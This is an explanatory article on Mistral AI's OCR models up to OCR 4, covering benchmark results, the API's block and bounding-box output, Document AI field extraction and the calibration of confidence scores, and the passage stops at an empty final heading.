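# Mistral OCR 4: the document-reading model Mistral AI released in June 2026

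## Document reading by AI, and Mistral's first three OCR models

On June 23, 2026, the French company Mistral AI released Mistral OCR 4, a small AI model that turns PDFs, scans and office files into structured data. For each page, it returns the text, the position and type of every block (such as a paragraph, table or signature), and scores for how likely its reading is to be right. OCR stands for optical character recognition, which means turning an image of text into text that a computer can search and copy.

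Commercial OCR goes back to the 1950s, when David Shepard and his colleagues developed a machine whose first major customer, according to VentureBeat, was Reader's Digest. Companies now also want document parsing, which turns a page into text that keeps the page's structure, including headings, tables, formulas and reading order. Before OCR 4, Mistral released three models for this job, beginning in March 2025.

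### How software reads a page

A person looking at an invoice sees at once which number is the total, but the file itself holds much less information. Rangapur, Jimeno Yepes and colleagues (2026) point out in *OCRia-1 Technical Report* that a PDF exported from a word processor stores each letter and its position but doesn't mark which letters form a heading or a paragraph. They work for LlamaIndex, which sells a parser that competes with Mistral's. A scan or photograph holds only pixels. Software that extracts a table from an annual report must therefore work out that there is a table, where its columns run, and which number belongs under which header.

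Older systems did this in stages. One component found the regions of the page that held text, tables or pictures, and another recognised the characters inside each region. A last component rebuilt the layout, largely by rules of thumb, such as that large type near the top is probably a title and that numbers lined up vertically probably form a column. Mistakes in one stage carried over into the next. If the region finder cut a table in half, the later stages had little chance of rejoining it. Many engines left out the last stage and gave developers raw text with coordinates, so the developers had to rebuild the layout themselves, according to PyImageSearch, a site that sells courses on computer vision.

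A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and writes text, does the whole job in one step. It receives a picture of the page and writes out the contents, usually in Markdown, a plain-text notation in which a hash sign marks a heading and vertical bars separate table cells. It writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, based on the image and what it has already written. Rangapur and colleagues say that compact models of this kind, with one to four billion parameters, have replaced the rule-based pipelines in most open systems. These models read plain text well but do worse on complicated tables, where they put cells in the wrong place and drop rows from long tables.

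This approach introduces a new kind of error. When an older engine fails on a smudged word, it tends to print garbage, which is easy to spot. Where the image is unclear, a vision-language model may instead write plausible text that is not on the page. OmniAI's *The best open source OCR models* (2025) reports that Gemma 3, a Google model, invented text, omitted values and swapped words in output that looked correctly formatted until someone checked it closely. OmniAI sells document-extraction software, so it has a reason to emphasize other models' errors, but users of Mistral's models reported the same problem.

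Such errors do more harm when another model reads the parsed text. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a company splits its documents into passages and stores them. When somebody asks a question, software finds the most relevant passages and gives them to a language model, which uses them to answer. Suppose the parser shifts one row of a financial table by a column, so that revenue for 2024 appears under 2025. The table still looks well formed, the search finds it, and the language model reports the wrong revenue while citing the right document. Later steps can't repair the mistake because they work from the parsed text, not the original page.

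### The first model, March 2025

Mistral AI's *Changelog* (2026) dates the first model, Mistral OCR, to March 6, 2025. It extracted typed text, handwriting, tables, equations and pictures from PDFs and images. The developer Willison described it in *Mistral OCR* as a closed model that produced Markdown with optional embedded images. It cost $1 per 1,000 pages, or $1 per 2,000 pages in batch mode, where the customer sends many documents at once and waits for the results. VentureBeat reported that it could process up to 2,000 pages a minute on a single node.

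Mistral claimed an overall accuracy of 94.89%. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash came second in its table with 90.23%, while Microsoft's Azure OCR scored 89.52% and Google Document AI 83.42%. Mistral's model led in every category, with its highest score on scanned pages (98.96%) and its lowest on the multilingual part (89.55%). These numbers are hard to assess because Mistral used an unpublished internal test set. It said only that the set was text-only and drawn from papers and from PDFs on the web.

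Reducto, which sells a competing parser, tried the model on the day of release. Its *Mistral OCR vs. Gemini Flash 2.0* describes a page of a brokerage report on which Mistral OCR returned the first table as a picture, then wrote out that table's contents under the headers and caption of the second. It also added a column of repeated data that was not on the page. On a handwritten military medical form, it reported two ticked boxes as empty. It also misread characters, an older kind of OCR error, turning "JZP-110 Sales" into "I2P-110 Sales". Anyone who knows the drug code will catch that mistake, but the table with the wrong headers is much more dangerous because it looks correct.

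Reducto then ran 1,000 documents through Mistral OCR and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and measured how much a language model could extract correctly from each parser's output. Gemini reached 80.1% and Mistral 45.3%. Mistral scored lower partly because, on complex pages, its model often classified large regions as images and returned them as cropped pictures without any text. This may also partly explain why Mistral's own figure was so much higher, since a text-only test set gives a model fewer chances to mistake text for a picture. Reducto suggested another explanation, that Mistral's test documents resembled its training data. Without the test set, nobody outside Mistral can say how much each contributed.

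OmniAI designed its test more carefully and published the documents and code. OmniAI (2025) had each system convert 1,000 real and synthetic documents into text. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then filled in a fixed set of fields from that text, and OmniAI counted the fields that differed from the correct answers. Four mistakes in 31 fields, for example, give a score of 87%. Tests that compare strings of text heavily penalize harmless differences in layout, such as an address printed before a phone number instead of after it, but this method ignores them. In lists, however, it counts one wrong value as two mistakes. To check GPT-4o's own accuracy, OmniAI also gave it perfectly transcribed text, and it scored about 99%. Most of any further loss in a system's score therefore came from misreading the page.

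| System | Fields correct | Cost per 1,000 pages | Seconds per page |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniAI | 91.7% | $10.00 | 9.69 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 86.1% | $1.12 | 10.71 |
| Azure | 85.1% | $10.00 | 4.40 |
| GPT-4o | 75.5% | $18.37 | 24.85 |
| AWS Textract | 74.3% | $4.00 | 4.86 |
| Mistral OCR | 72.2% | $1.00 | 5.42 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 69.3% | $19.93 | 18.42 |
| Google Document AI | 67.8% | $1.50 | 3.19 |
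| GPT-4o Mini | 64.8% | $0.97 | 22.73 |
| Unstructured | 50.8% | $20.00 | 7.99 |

OmniAI's product came first in its own test, so the ranking of the other models is more informative. In Mistral's launch table, its model scored six points above Gemini 2.0 Flash. OmniAI found it 14 points below, and Reducto 35 points below. Both testers had an interest in making a new competitor look bad, but neither was selling Gemini, and they used different documents. In OmniAI's follow-up of March 28, 2025, two of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models (which anyone can download and run) also scored around 75%, slightly ahead of Mistral OCR, although they were general-purpose models and Mistral's was specialized for reading documents. Mistral's first model did offer a low price and good speed. Gemini cost only 12 cents more per 1,000 pages but took twice as long.

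### OCR 2, May 2025

Mistral AI released the second model on May 22, 2025, eleven weeks after the first. Its page output was much the same: Markdown text, the coordinates of any pictures, and some metadata. It added a feature called annotations, released with Document AI, Mistral's layer on top of the OCR model that puts the extracted text into fields the customer defines. A customer could ask for a description of each chart or figure, or supply a template for the whole document and get it back filled in, with the amounts from an invoice or the clauses of a contract. At first this worked only on documents of up to eight pages, but Mistral AI removed that limit in January 2026.

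At launch, plain reading still cost $1 per 1,000 pages and annotated pages cost $3, according to The Decoder's article *Mistral's Document AI extracts text from documents and notes with high accuracy*.

Mistral now claimed accuracy above 99% across languages. Microsoft's *Mistral Document AI (25.05)* (2025), a catalog page for Azure cloud customers, reprints Mistral's tables, which do not fully support the claim. One table gives a single multilingual score of 99.02%, but the eleven languages listed separately average about 98.7%, and four score below 99%: Turkish (97.00%), Chinese (97.11%), Hindi (97.55%) and Romanian (98.79%). Mistral's model leads the three rival systems in all eleven. The same page gives an overall accuracy of 94.89%, with scores for mathematics, scans and tables that match the first model's launch figures to the second decimal. Evidently Mistral or Microsoft reused the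 old results under the new name, so these scores do not show whether OCR 2 read pages better than its predecessor.

### OCR 3, December 2025

OCR 3, which Mistral released on December 18, 2025, was a bigger step. It could return tables as HTML, which, unlike ordinary Markdown, can represent cells that span several rows or columns. Customers could also choose to separate page headers and footers from the main text, so that a running title no longer interrupted a sentence. Microsoft's *mistral-document-ai-2512* lists the other improvements Mistral advertised, in reading cursive handwriting, notes written over printed forms, and scans that are skewed, noisy or low-resolution.

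The list price doubled to $2 per 1,000 pages, or $1 in batch mode. Annotated pages stayed at $3, according to Mistral AI's *OCR 3*.

Mistral's headline claim for OCR 3 was a 74% win rate over OCR 2. The Decoder's *Mistral OCR 3 promises better, cheaper document analysis* reports this correctly, but VentureBeat described it as a win rate against competing products. Mistral published separate accuracy figures for rivals, again from internal tests, which PyImageSearch collected. OCR 3 scored 88.9% on handwriting, against 78.2% for Azure and 57.2% for the Chinese company DeepSeek's OCR model. It scored 96.6% on complex tables, against 85.9% for Azure and 84.8% for Amazon's Textract.

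CodeSOTA, a website that publishes benchmark comparisons, ran OCR 3 on two public test sets within days of the release. Its *Mistral OCR 3* reports a score of 79.75 on OmniDocBench, a set of 1,355 page images where the overall score averages separate marks for text, tables and formulas. PaddleOCR-VL, an open-weight parser, scored 92.86 in the same comparison. The 13-point gap is uncertain because CodeSOTA does not mark the PaddleOCR-VL figure as coming from its own test, and its overall score for Mistral adds up only if it marked formulas by a different measure from the one in its stated method. The scores for reading tables are easier to compare because they use the same measure, and there the gap is wider, with OCR 3 at 70.9% and PaddleOCR-VL at 93.5%.

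That 70.9% and Mistral's claimed 96.6% for tables come from different documents and quite possibly from different scoring rules, so the gap between them does not show that either is wrong. But a buyer who had seen only the launch figures would have expected tables to be a strength.

In CodeSOTA's run, text accuracy was 97.9% on academic papers and on magazines, 95.8% on research reports, and 67.0% on newspapers. Table accuracy on newspapers was 58.3%. English scored 94% and Chinese 86%. Newspapers combine small type with many narrow columns, and their low scores fit reports from early users, relayed by PyImageSearch, that OCR 3 sometimes forced ordinary text into a table when columns were irregular. Some of those users also warned that tidy output could hide a wrong digit, and that a person should check financial data.

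OCR 3 scored 25.2% on the 7,400 English samples of OCRBench v2, while the best vision-language models scored between 55% and 62%. The low score mostly reflects the benchmark's range of 21 kinds of task, many of which Mistral did not build the model to do, such as answering questions about a picture or locating an object in it. On those, OCR 3 scored zero or gained points by accident. It scored 79.1% over 200 samples on reading a full page, the task closest to its purpose. Its 4.4% on parsing tables is harder to discount. CodeSOTA attributes that result to the format the benchmark expects, which seems likely given the 70.9% on OmniDocBench, but it did not rescore the tables in another format to check.

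### What OCR 3 did not return

Businesses that wanted to act on their documents needed more than accurate text, but OCR 3 did not give the text's position on the page. In a sample response in Mistral AI's *Document AI OCR processor*, one page of a research paper comes back as a single string of Markdown, with corner coordinates for the figure but none for the paragraphs around it. The option that returns positions and types for blocks of text works only with OCR 4 or newer.

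Older OCR engines had routinely supplied coordinates, but the newer approach did not. A clerk who doubted an invoice total had to hunt for it on the scan, because the software could not highlight the spot. A program that had to black out names could find them in the text but could not determine which part of the page to cover.

Confidence scores, which estimate how likely a system's reading is to be right, were a partial exception. By May 2026, a month before OCR 4, Mistral's own service could already return them for each word or page, but customers who used the model through Microsoft's cloud could not get them. One such customer, Vu Thi Mai Linh, needed the scores to find badly scanned regions (*Azure Mistral OCR API does not support confidence_scores_granularity parameter*, 2026). A Microsoft moderator offered several workarounds, including running every document a second time through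 Microsoft's own OCR product and matching its scores to Mistral's text word by word. Even on Mistral's own service, a low score marked a doubtful word in the text but did not show where on the page a person should check it. Mistral AI said that bounding boxes, the rectangles that supply that location, were the feature customers had requested most.

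## What OCR 4 returns for a page: text, boxes, block types and JSON fields

OCR 4 supplies that location in a list of blocks that accompanies the Markdown text. The list is in its own field, so a program built for OCR 3 should keep working. *Mistral OCR 4*, documentation from AI/ML API, a company that resells access to the model, lists the two versions as fully compatible.

### One request, step by step

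A program uses OCR 4 through an API (application programming interface), sending a request over the internet and getting back a reply in JSON. JSON is a plain-text format in which every value has a name, as in `"width": 1700`.

A request must name a model and supply a document. A developer can give the document's public web address, upload the file to Mistral beforehand, or include it in the request as encoded text. Mistral AI accepts PDF, Word, PowerPoint and Excel files, OpenDocument text, EPUB books, LaTeX source and several rarer formats, as well as photographs and scans in JPEG, PNG, TIFF, HEIC and other image formats. An uploaded document can be up to 1,000 pages and 50 MB. The developer can also select pages by number, counting from zero.

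The developer can set the model to `mistral-ocr-latest`, which always points to Mistral's newest OCR model, or to a fixed version. With `mistral-ocr-latest`, the output can change whenever Mistral releases a new model, but the response records which version ran. Mistral deprecated the June release on September 29, 2026, and directs new users to OCR 4.1, according to Mistral AI's *OCR 4.0*.

Everything else is optional. The setting `include_blocks` adds the list of blocks. Other settings add confidence scores or offer the same choices for tables, headers and footers as OCR 3. Mistral AI wrote in its launch post that every request returns boxes, block types and scores, but these are optional according to its developer documentation and Opper's *OCR*, another reseller's guide. A developer who relies on the launch post and leaves the settings out will get text and no blocks. Older models accept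 `include_blocks` but return an empty list, so a program could mistake a page full of text for a blank one.

The reply has one entry per page. Each entry contains the page's text as a single Markdown string, the page's dimensions in pixels, any pictures, tables and links, and the blocks in reading order. On a two-column page, the whole left column should come before the right. Every block has a type, its content and four coordinates, which give the horizontal and vertical position of its top-left corner, then of its bottom-right corner. Each picture is marked in the Markdown by a placeholder, such as `img-0.jpeg`, and its block has the same identifier, so a program can put the picture back in its place. Tables work the same way if the developer asks for them separately.

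Mistral's sample reply shows this format, but it can't be used to judge how well the boxes fit, because Mistral evidently assembled it by hand. A figure from the second page of a research paper appears on the first page with its second-page coordinates, so its box overlaps the title's.

### The thirteen block types

Mistral AI lists these types:

| Type | What it marks |
|---|---|
| `text` | A paragraph of body text |
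| `title` | The document's title or a section heading |
| `list` | A bulleted or numbered list |
| `table` | A table |
| `image` | A picture, chart or other image |
| `equation` | A mathematical equation |
| `caption` | The caption of a figure or table |
| `code` | A block of computer code |
| `references` | A bibliography |
| `aside_text` | A sidebar, callout or note in the margin |
| `header` | The running header of a page |
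| `footer` | The running footer of a page |
| `signature` | A signature |

These types all describe a block's role in the layout, and none of them marks a total, a due date, an address or a ticked box. An invoice total would normally come back as `text` or as part of a `table`, and a program has to find it in the content. The `title` type covers both the name of a document and every heading inside it, so it doesn't distinguish a chapter from a subsection. The Markdown shows the heading level by the number of hash signs, so a developer who needs the hierarchy has to use the Markdown along with the block types.

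A signature block's content is the name if it is legible, and is empty otherwise. Microsoft's catalog page for Azure customers, *mistral-ocr-4-0*, suggests using the block type to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether somebody has signed a form. A program that does this should check whether a signature block exists and ignore its content, or it will treat every illegible signature as missing. Even then, the block shows only that something on the page looks like a signature, and doesn't confirm that the right person signed.

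OCR 4 draws boxes around whole paragraphs rather than individual words. A table gets a single box, with no separate boxes for its cells. The optional word-level confidence scores come without coordinates, so OCR 4 offers less than older engines that located every word when a task needs those positions.

### An invoice, in pixels and inches

Take a one-page invoice with a title, a table of two items, a total and a signature. The invoice and all the values below are invented, as an illustration. The Markdown part of the reply might look like this:

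```
# Invoice 2026-0417

| Item | Quantity | Unit price | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copier paper, box | 40 | $24.50 | $980.00 |
| Delivery | 1 | $60.00 | $60.00 |

Total due, with 8% sales tax: $1,123.20

R. Adler
```

With `include_blocks` on, the same page entry would also contain something like this, shortened here:

```json
"dimensions": {"dpi": 200, "height": 2200, "width": 1700},
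"blocks": [
  {"type": "title",
   "top_left_x": 150, "top_left_y": 150,
   "bottom_right_x": 820, "bottom_right_y": 230,
   "content": "Invoice 2026-0417"},
  {"type": "table",
   "top_left_x": 150, "top_left_y": 420,
   "bottom_right_x": 1550, "bottom_right_y": 760,
   "content": "| Item | Quantity | Unit price | ..."},
  {"type": "text",
   "top_left_x": 1050, "top_left_y": 820,
   "bottom_right_x": 1550, "bottom_right_y": 880,
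   "content": "Total due, with 8% sales tax: $1,123.20"},
  {"type": "signature",
   "top_left_x": 1020, "top_left_y": 1700,
   "bottom_right_x": 1480, "bottom_right_y": 1840,
   "content": "R. Adler"}
]
```

The coordinates are in pixels, measured from the top-left corner of the page image. Here the image is 1,700 pixels wide and 2,200 high at 200 dots per inch (dpi), the size in most of Mistral's samples, which corresponds to a US letter sheet of 8.5 by 11 inches. Dividing the total's coordinates by 200 gives its position on paper in inches. Its box runs from 5.25 to 7.75 inches from the left edge and from 4.1 to 4.4 inches from the top, which places it on the right-hand side, a little above the middle of the page.

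A program that shows the page on a screen can use fractions of the page's width and height instead of inches, because the fractions stay the same at any zoom level. Dividing the horizontal coordinates by the page's width and the vertical ones by its height puts the box between 62% and 91% of the way across and between 37% and 40% of the way down.

Converting box positions to inches can give wrong results. For a photographed parking receipt, Mistral's sample reply gives 1,806 by 3,210 pixels at 200 dpi, which would make the receipt about nine inches wide and sixteen inches long. The dpi value evidently doesn't reflect the paper's real size when the input is a photograph. Opper's sample reply gives a page of 612 by 792, a letter sheet measured in points (72 to the inch). A program that assumed 1,700 by 2,200, the size of a letter sheet at 200 dpi, would put every box in that reply in the wrong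 place.

To draw the box on the PDF itself, a developer also has to flip the vertical axis, because PDF coordinates normally start at the bottom-left corner. The total's box then spans 378 to 558 points from the left edge and 475.2 to 496.8 points from the bottom. Without the flip, the highlight lands in the blank space between the total and the signature.

### Citing, redacting and splitting the invoice

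Suppose an accounts clerk asks a company's search system for the total of invoice 2026-0417. The system retrieves the passage with the total, and a language model answers "$1,123.20". The system could already link to the invoice with OCR 3, but with OCR 4 it can also open the page and draw a yellow rectangle around the line containing the total, so the clerk can check the answer against the printed number in a second or two. If OCR 4 misread a digit, the rectangle would still be in the right place and the clerk would see the mismatch.

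In Mistral's format, an ordinary text block has no identifier, so the developer's system must store each passage with its page number and coordinates, and keep track of which passage the language model used. If the answer comes from a table cell, the highlight covers the entire table, so on a page-long price list the clerk still has to search for the right cell.

To redact signatures before the company shares the invoice, a program can find every block of type `signature` and black out its box, which in this example spans 5.1 to 7.4 inches across and 8.5 to 9.2 inches down. A margin of a few pixels is sensible because pen strokes tend to stray. On a scan, the program overwrites the pixels, but in a PDF a black rectangle may only cover the original, so the program has to remove what is underneath. It also has to delete "R. Adler" from the Markdown and the block's content, or the name will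 still turn up in a search.

Redacting names inside paragraphs is harder. OCR 4 gives only the paragraph's rectangle, so a program must either black out the whole paragraph or find the name with another tool. Mistral AI lists redaction among the uses of OCR 4, but the boxes alone aren't precise enough for this common kind. A missed block also does more harm in redaction than in search, because the signature or name stays visible to whoever receives the file.

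The third use is splitting text into pieces for a RAG system to search. A simple splitter cuts the text after a fixed number of characters. If it cuts this invoice after 120 characters, the first piece ends with "$24." and the next begins with "50 | $980.00 |". This splits the unit price and leaves the second piece without column headings, so a language model that receives it can't tell a quantity from an amount. Real systems use longer pieces, often with some overlap, but they can still cut a longer document in the middle of a table or a number.

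Splitting at block boundaries keeps a table whole. Splitters could already do some of this by cutting Markdown at blank lines and headings. Block types also let a program keep a caption with its figure, treat a bibliography differently from the main text, and leave out page footers, which would otherwise repeat throughout the collection.

However, a block doesn't always make a good passage on its own. "Total due, with 8% sales tax: $1,123.20" doesn't identify the invoice, so a developer would want to attach the title and perhaps the supplier's name. Tables that run over a page break also need attention, because OCR 4 lists blocks page by page and Mistral's format has no field that links the two halves. The second half may arrive without its column headings.

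### Document AI: filling in the customer's fields

An accounting program usually needs an invoice number, an amount and a date in separate fields rather than a page of Markdown. A customer can write code to extract these from the blocks, or use Document AI, which uses the same API with a few more settings and costs more per page.

The customer sends a JSON schema with the document. A schema lists the fields the customer wants and the kind of value each must hold, such as text, a number, or one of a fixed set of choices. It can also include a description of each field, which serves as an instruction, and the customer can add a general prompt for the whole document. For the invoice, the schema might ask for the invoice number, the total, the tax, the due date, and whether somebody signed it. The result, again as an illustration, could be:

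```json
{
  "invoice_number": "2026-0417",
  "total_due": 1123.20,
  "tax": 83.20,
  "due_date": null,
  "signed": true
}
```

After OCR 4 reads the document, Mistral's service passes the Markdown and the schema to a second model, `mistral-small-2603`, which fills in these fields. The name fits Mistral Small 4, which Mistral AI's *Models* dates to March 16, 2026. According to Mistral AI's *Annotations*, this model can also use pictures, but it receives only the first eight that OCR 4 extracted from the document.

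This division of work creates errors that a perfect reading of the page would not prevent. For example, the invoice gives a tax rate of 8% and a total that includes tax, but no amount of tax, so the second model has to calculate one. If it took 8% of the total, it would return $89.86 instead of the correct $83.20, and the accounting program would accept that as a valid number. Searching the page for the amount would not catch the error, because neither figure is printed there.

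The due date is a different problem, because this invoice doesn't have one. The schema above allows an empty value, but every field is required in Mistral AI's developer notebook, *Extract Data from Documents via Annotations*. A language model that must put text into a date field may well invent a date, perhaps thirty days after another date on the page. The notebook's schema also requires the second model to label every picture "graph", "text", "table" or "image", and the label will fit the schema even if the model calls a table a graph.

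The "signed" field is risky to rely on because, according to Mistral's description, the second model gets the Markdown and some pictures but not the list of blocks. In this example, the name "R. Adler" at the foot of the text suggests a signature. But an illegible signature has empty content and may leave no trace in the Markdown, leaving the second model with no evidence of it. A customer who needs to know whether a document has a signature would do better to look for a `signature` block directly.

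Errors from the first step also pass into the second. If OCR 4 reads $1,123.20 as $1,723.20, the second model has no image of the page to check it against. It could compare the total with the items, which add up to only $1,040, but it isn't instructed to. According to an earlier version of Mistral AI's *Annotations*, the service previously turned every page of a PDF into an image and sent those images to the second model, independently of the OCR. The second model could still misread a page, but the OCR model's mistakes didn't affect its output, and a customer could compare the two readings. Now the fields come from the Markdown, so agreement between them is weak evidence that either is right.

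A field such as `total_due` also comes back without box coordinates. To highlight its source, the customer's program has to search the blocks for the same number, allowing for the dollar sign and comma that the second model dropped. This is easy enough for the total, but it fails for the calculated tax and is ambiguous when the same amount appears in several blocks.

Document AI sometimes returns the Markdown without the fields. In an answer about the 2025 version, Microsoft explained that the service checks the second model's output against the schema and can return an empty result if the output doesn't fit, for example because it was cut off or because one document contained several forms. Microsoft also warned users of that version that this step could be slow and might time out, and that its content filters applied only to the filled-in fields, not to the plain OCR text. A customer's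 program therefore needs a fallback for documents that OCR 4 has read but Document AI has failed to convert.

A separate setting lets the customer supply a schema for pictures. The service then calls a vision-language model once for each extracted picture, so a report with 40 charts needs 40 further calls. The limit of eight doesn't apply here. The request can set a minimum picture size and a maximum number of pictures, which should avoid calls for logos and other decoration.

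Mistral's example of this feature uses two scatter plots that compare AI models by performance and cost. The second model correctly calls the picture a scatter plot and writes that the position of Pixtral 12B, one of Mistral's own models, suggests a strong balance of performance and cost efficiency. It gives no values for any of the points. The example's schema specified a summary, so the response is fair, but it is an interpretation of the chart. A customer who wants the data has to ask for it in the schema and then check the numbers.

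### What Mistral has not published, and what it rules out

Mistral AI calls OCR 4 "a small, focused model" and says that it fits in a single container, a software package that a company can run on its own servers. Mistral AI does not give the number of parameters, the architecture or the training data in the launch post or the developer documentation. It keeps separate technical documentation for its models, with an entry for OCR 4 dated June 23, 2026. Microsoft's catalog lists a context window of 128,000 tokens and an output limit of 4,096 tokens, but no model size. The output limit can hardly apply to a whole document, since a report of several hundred pages would not fit. It may apply to each page, in which case a very dense table could exceed it.

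The training data matters most to a buyer who wants to judge the test results. Without a description of it, nobody outside Mistral can rule out an overlap between OCR 4's training and test data, which Reducto suspected with the first model. Without a description of the architecture, a developer can't tell whether one model produces both the text and the boxes or a separate component draws the boxes, and so can't predict whether the two will tend to fail on the same pages.

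Mistral describes OCR 4 as "a document-understanding model, not a decision-maker", and says customers should not use it for medical diagnosis, legal advice or judgment, high-stakes financial decisions or safety-critical systems. It also excludes audio, video and anything that needs an answer in real time. The real-time exclusion seems inconsistent with Microsoft's catalog page, which advertises a reply format that would let software agents start acting before OCR 4 has finished the document.

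In the same launch post, Mistral recommends OCR 4 for agents that fill in forms, process invoices and check compliance, especially in law, finance and healthcare. Mistral seems to distinguish between reading a document and deciding what to do about it, which is clear enough for a diagnosis but less clear for an invoice. If a program reads "$1,123.20", matches it to an order and pays it without human review, OCR 4 has only read the page, but a misread digit can still cause a wrong payment. Mistral does not define "high-stakes", so each customer has to decide which amounts are large enough for a person to check.

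## Confidence scores and when a person should check

Mistral AI promotes confidence scores as a way to limit how much a reviewer has to read. A program accepts the words with high scores and sends the rest to the reviewer. This works only if misread words usually get lower scores than correct ones.

### What OCR 4 reports

A developer requests confidence scores with the `confidence_scores_granularity` setting. The value `page` returns two numbers between 0 and 1 for each page, `average_page_confidence_score` and `minimum_page_confidence_score`. The value `word` adds a list, `word_confidence_scores`. According to Mistral AI's guide, each entry has the word's `text`, its `confidence`, and a `start_index` for its position in the Markdown. OCR 4.1 added a third value, `block`, in July 2026.

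The page average is useful for finding bad scans, because a faded page lowers the scores of many words at once. A single misread digit barely changes it. On a page of 400 words, 399 scores of 0.999 and one of 0.40 average 0.9975. The page minimum would be 0.40, but a long page may well contain one low score even if every word is right. A reviewer needs the word scores to find individual errors.

Mistral's sample reply lists eight confidence scores for a page of six words, because the heading's hash sign and a line break also have scores. A program should skip these two when it picks words for review. The sample gives the page average as 0.9946, but the eight scores average 0.9964. Mistral may average over something other than the listed entries, or may have made up the numbers for the sample.

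### From token probabilities to a score

Mistral AI does not state how it computes the scores. A model that writes text usually yields them as a by-product. At each step it assigns a probability to every token it could write next, and software can combine the probabilities of the tokens that make up a word. Yao, Kulshrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, used the geometric mean to score answers to questions about text in images:

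$$s = \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i\right)$$

Here *n* is the number of tokens and *p* is the probability of each one. Suppose a model writes an invoice total as four tokens with probabilities of 0.99, 0.99, 0.60 and 0.99 (invented numbers). The geometric mean is 0.87, the product is 0.58 and the lowest probability is 0.60. A program that sends everything below 0.80 to a reviewer would send this total if it used the product or the lowest probability, but not if it used the geometric mean.

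Mistral's scores may come from tokens, since entries in its sample such as " Mistral" and " OCR" start with a space, as language-model tokens often do. The sample doesn't show how Mistral combines the probabilities or whether it adjusts them afterwards.

The text the model has already written also affects these probabilities. If a smudged word follows "Total", the model may give "due" a high probability mainly because "due" often comes next.

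### Calibration

Calibration is how closely the scores match the share of readings that are in fact right. If the scores are well calibrated, about 95% of the words with a score of 0.95 are correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts words into *M* groups by score and compares each group's average score with its accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{N}\left|\text{acc}_m-\text{conf}_m\right|$$

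Here, *N* is the total number of words, *n* is the number in a group, *acc* is the share of the group that is right, and *conf* is the group's average score. Suppose 1,000 words are split into two groups, again with invented numbers. In a group of 800, the average score is 0.98 and 99% of the words are right, a gap of 0.01. In the other 200, the average score is 0.90 but only 75% are right, a gap of 0.15. The ECE is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.038. That looks small even though 25% of the words in the lower-scoring group are wrong, compared with the 10% expected from their average score.

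Scores with a low ECE can also be useless for review. If 99.5% of words are right and the model gives every word a score of 0.995, the ECE is zero, but no threshold can separate the errors from the correct words. Researchers therefore also report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

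*Bigger or Cheaper?* (2026), a study of vision-language models on degraded images, compared two confidence signals on the same answers from one model. The model's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.011 and an AUROC of 0.56, while a signal from inside the model had an ECE of 0.053 and an AUROC of 0.95. The stated confidence had the lower calibration error but was much worse at separating correct answers from wrong ones.

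### A review threshold, worked through

The numbers in this example are invented. A company runs 1,000 pages of 400 words each through an OCR model, which gets 2,000 of the 400,000 words (0.5%) wrong. The company sets a threshold that flags the 8,000 words (2%) with the lowest confidence scores, and these include 70% of the errors.

A reviewer who checks all 8,000 flagged words finds 1,400 errors, about one in every six words checked, and misses the other 600. At ten seconds a word, this takes about 22 hours, while proofreading all 1,000 pages at 100 words a minute would take 67. Checking 8,000 words at random would find only about 40 errors, so scores this good are very useful. But 600 missed errors in 1,000 pages is still a lot if the pages are invoices.

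*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) recommends reporting coverage, the share such a system accepts without review, together with selective risk, the average loss on what it accepts. Here coverage is 98%. If every wrong word counts equally, the selective risk is 600 errors in 392,000 accepted words, or about 0.15%.

With well-calibrated scores, the company could estimate those 600 errors without checking any more words, because the accepted words would have an average score of about 0.9985, which implies 1.5 errors per 1,000 words. If the model is overconfident and the average is 0.9998, the company will expect about 80 errors but still have 600.

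Poor scores also change what the reviewer sees. Suppose the company had chosen a fixed cutoff, such as 0.80, in the expectation that it would flag 2% of words:

| Scores | Words flagged | Errors found | Words checked per error | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As expected | 8,000 | 1,400 | 6 | 600 |
| Too high, same order | 2,000 | 1,000 | 2 | 1,000 |
| Too low, same order | 40,000 | 1,800 | 22 | 200 |
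| Poor order | 8,000 | 600 | 13 | 1,400 |

The company can correct for scores that are too high or too low by moving the cutoff, as long as the scores still rank the words in the same order. If they rank the words poorly, no cutoff will restore the original result. In the overconfident case, half of the flagged words turn out to be wrong, so the reviewer may think the system is working very well while 1,000 errors go through unseen.

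Mistral AI's developer notebook colors words by confidence score: red below 60%, orange from 60%, yellow from 80%, and white from 95%. The notebook contains no explanation of these cutoffs. If the scores were perfectly calibrated, a 400-word page on which every word scored 95% would contain about 20 errors, all shown in white. The cutoffs are fine for a demonstration, but a company should test them before using them to decide which words a person checks.

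A cutoff also may not carry over to worse images. *Bigger or Cheaper?* set each model's cutoff so that it answered 90% of clean images, then applied the same cutoff to images with glare. For a model with two billion parameters, the share of accepted answers that were wrong rose from 2% to 18%. For a model with seven billion parameters, no accepted answers were wrong in either condition, but it answered only 44% of the images with glare. A company that sets its cutoff on clean PDFs and later receives phone photos could see either result.

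### Missing lines and fluent inventions

Word scores cover only the words the model wrote. If OCR 4 skips a line of text or a row in a long table, the missing text gets no scores, and the page average can stay at 0.99. The reviewer in the example above would never see such errors, because the system highlights only words in the output.

The model may give high scores to text it invents, because each word of a fluent sentence is easy to predict from the words before it, whether or not the sentence is on the page. In *Reading or Guessing?*, Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026) compared five open-weight vision-language models with two traditional OCR systems on printed Ancient Greek and Arabic editions. When they altered characters in the images, every vision-language model strayed further from the displayed text than either traditional system did. They also found that similar-looking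 errors can differ in how much they depend on the image.

*PP-OCRv6* (2026), a report on a competing OCR system by its makers, shows examples of general-purpose models such as GPT-5.5 correcting misspellings that were on the page. The makers chose these examples, so we can't tell from them how often this happens. But for a company that needs an exact copy of a contract or a part number, a silent correction is an error, and it is likely to get a high confidence score because the corrected word is more common.

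Mistral's guide lists confidence scores for pages, blocks and words, but none for the fields that the second model in Document AI fills in.

### What researchers have measured

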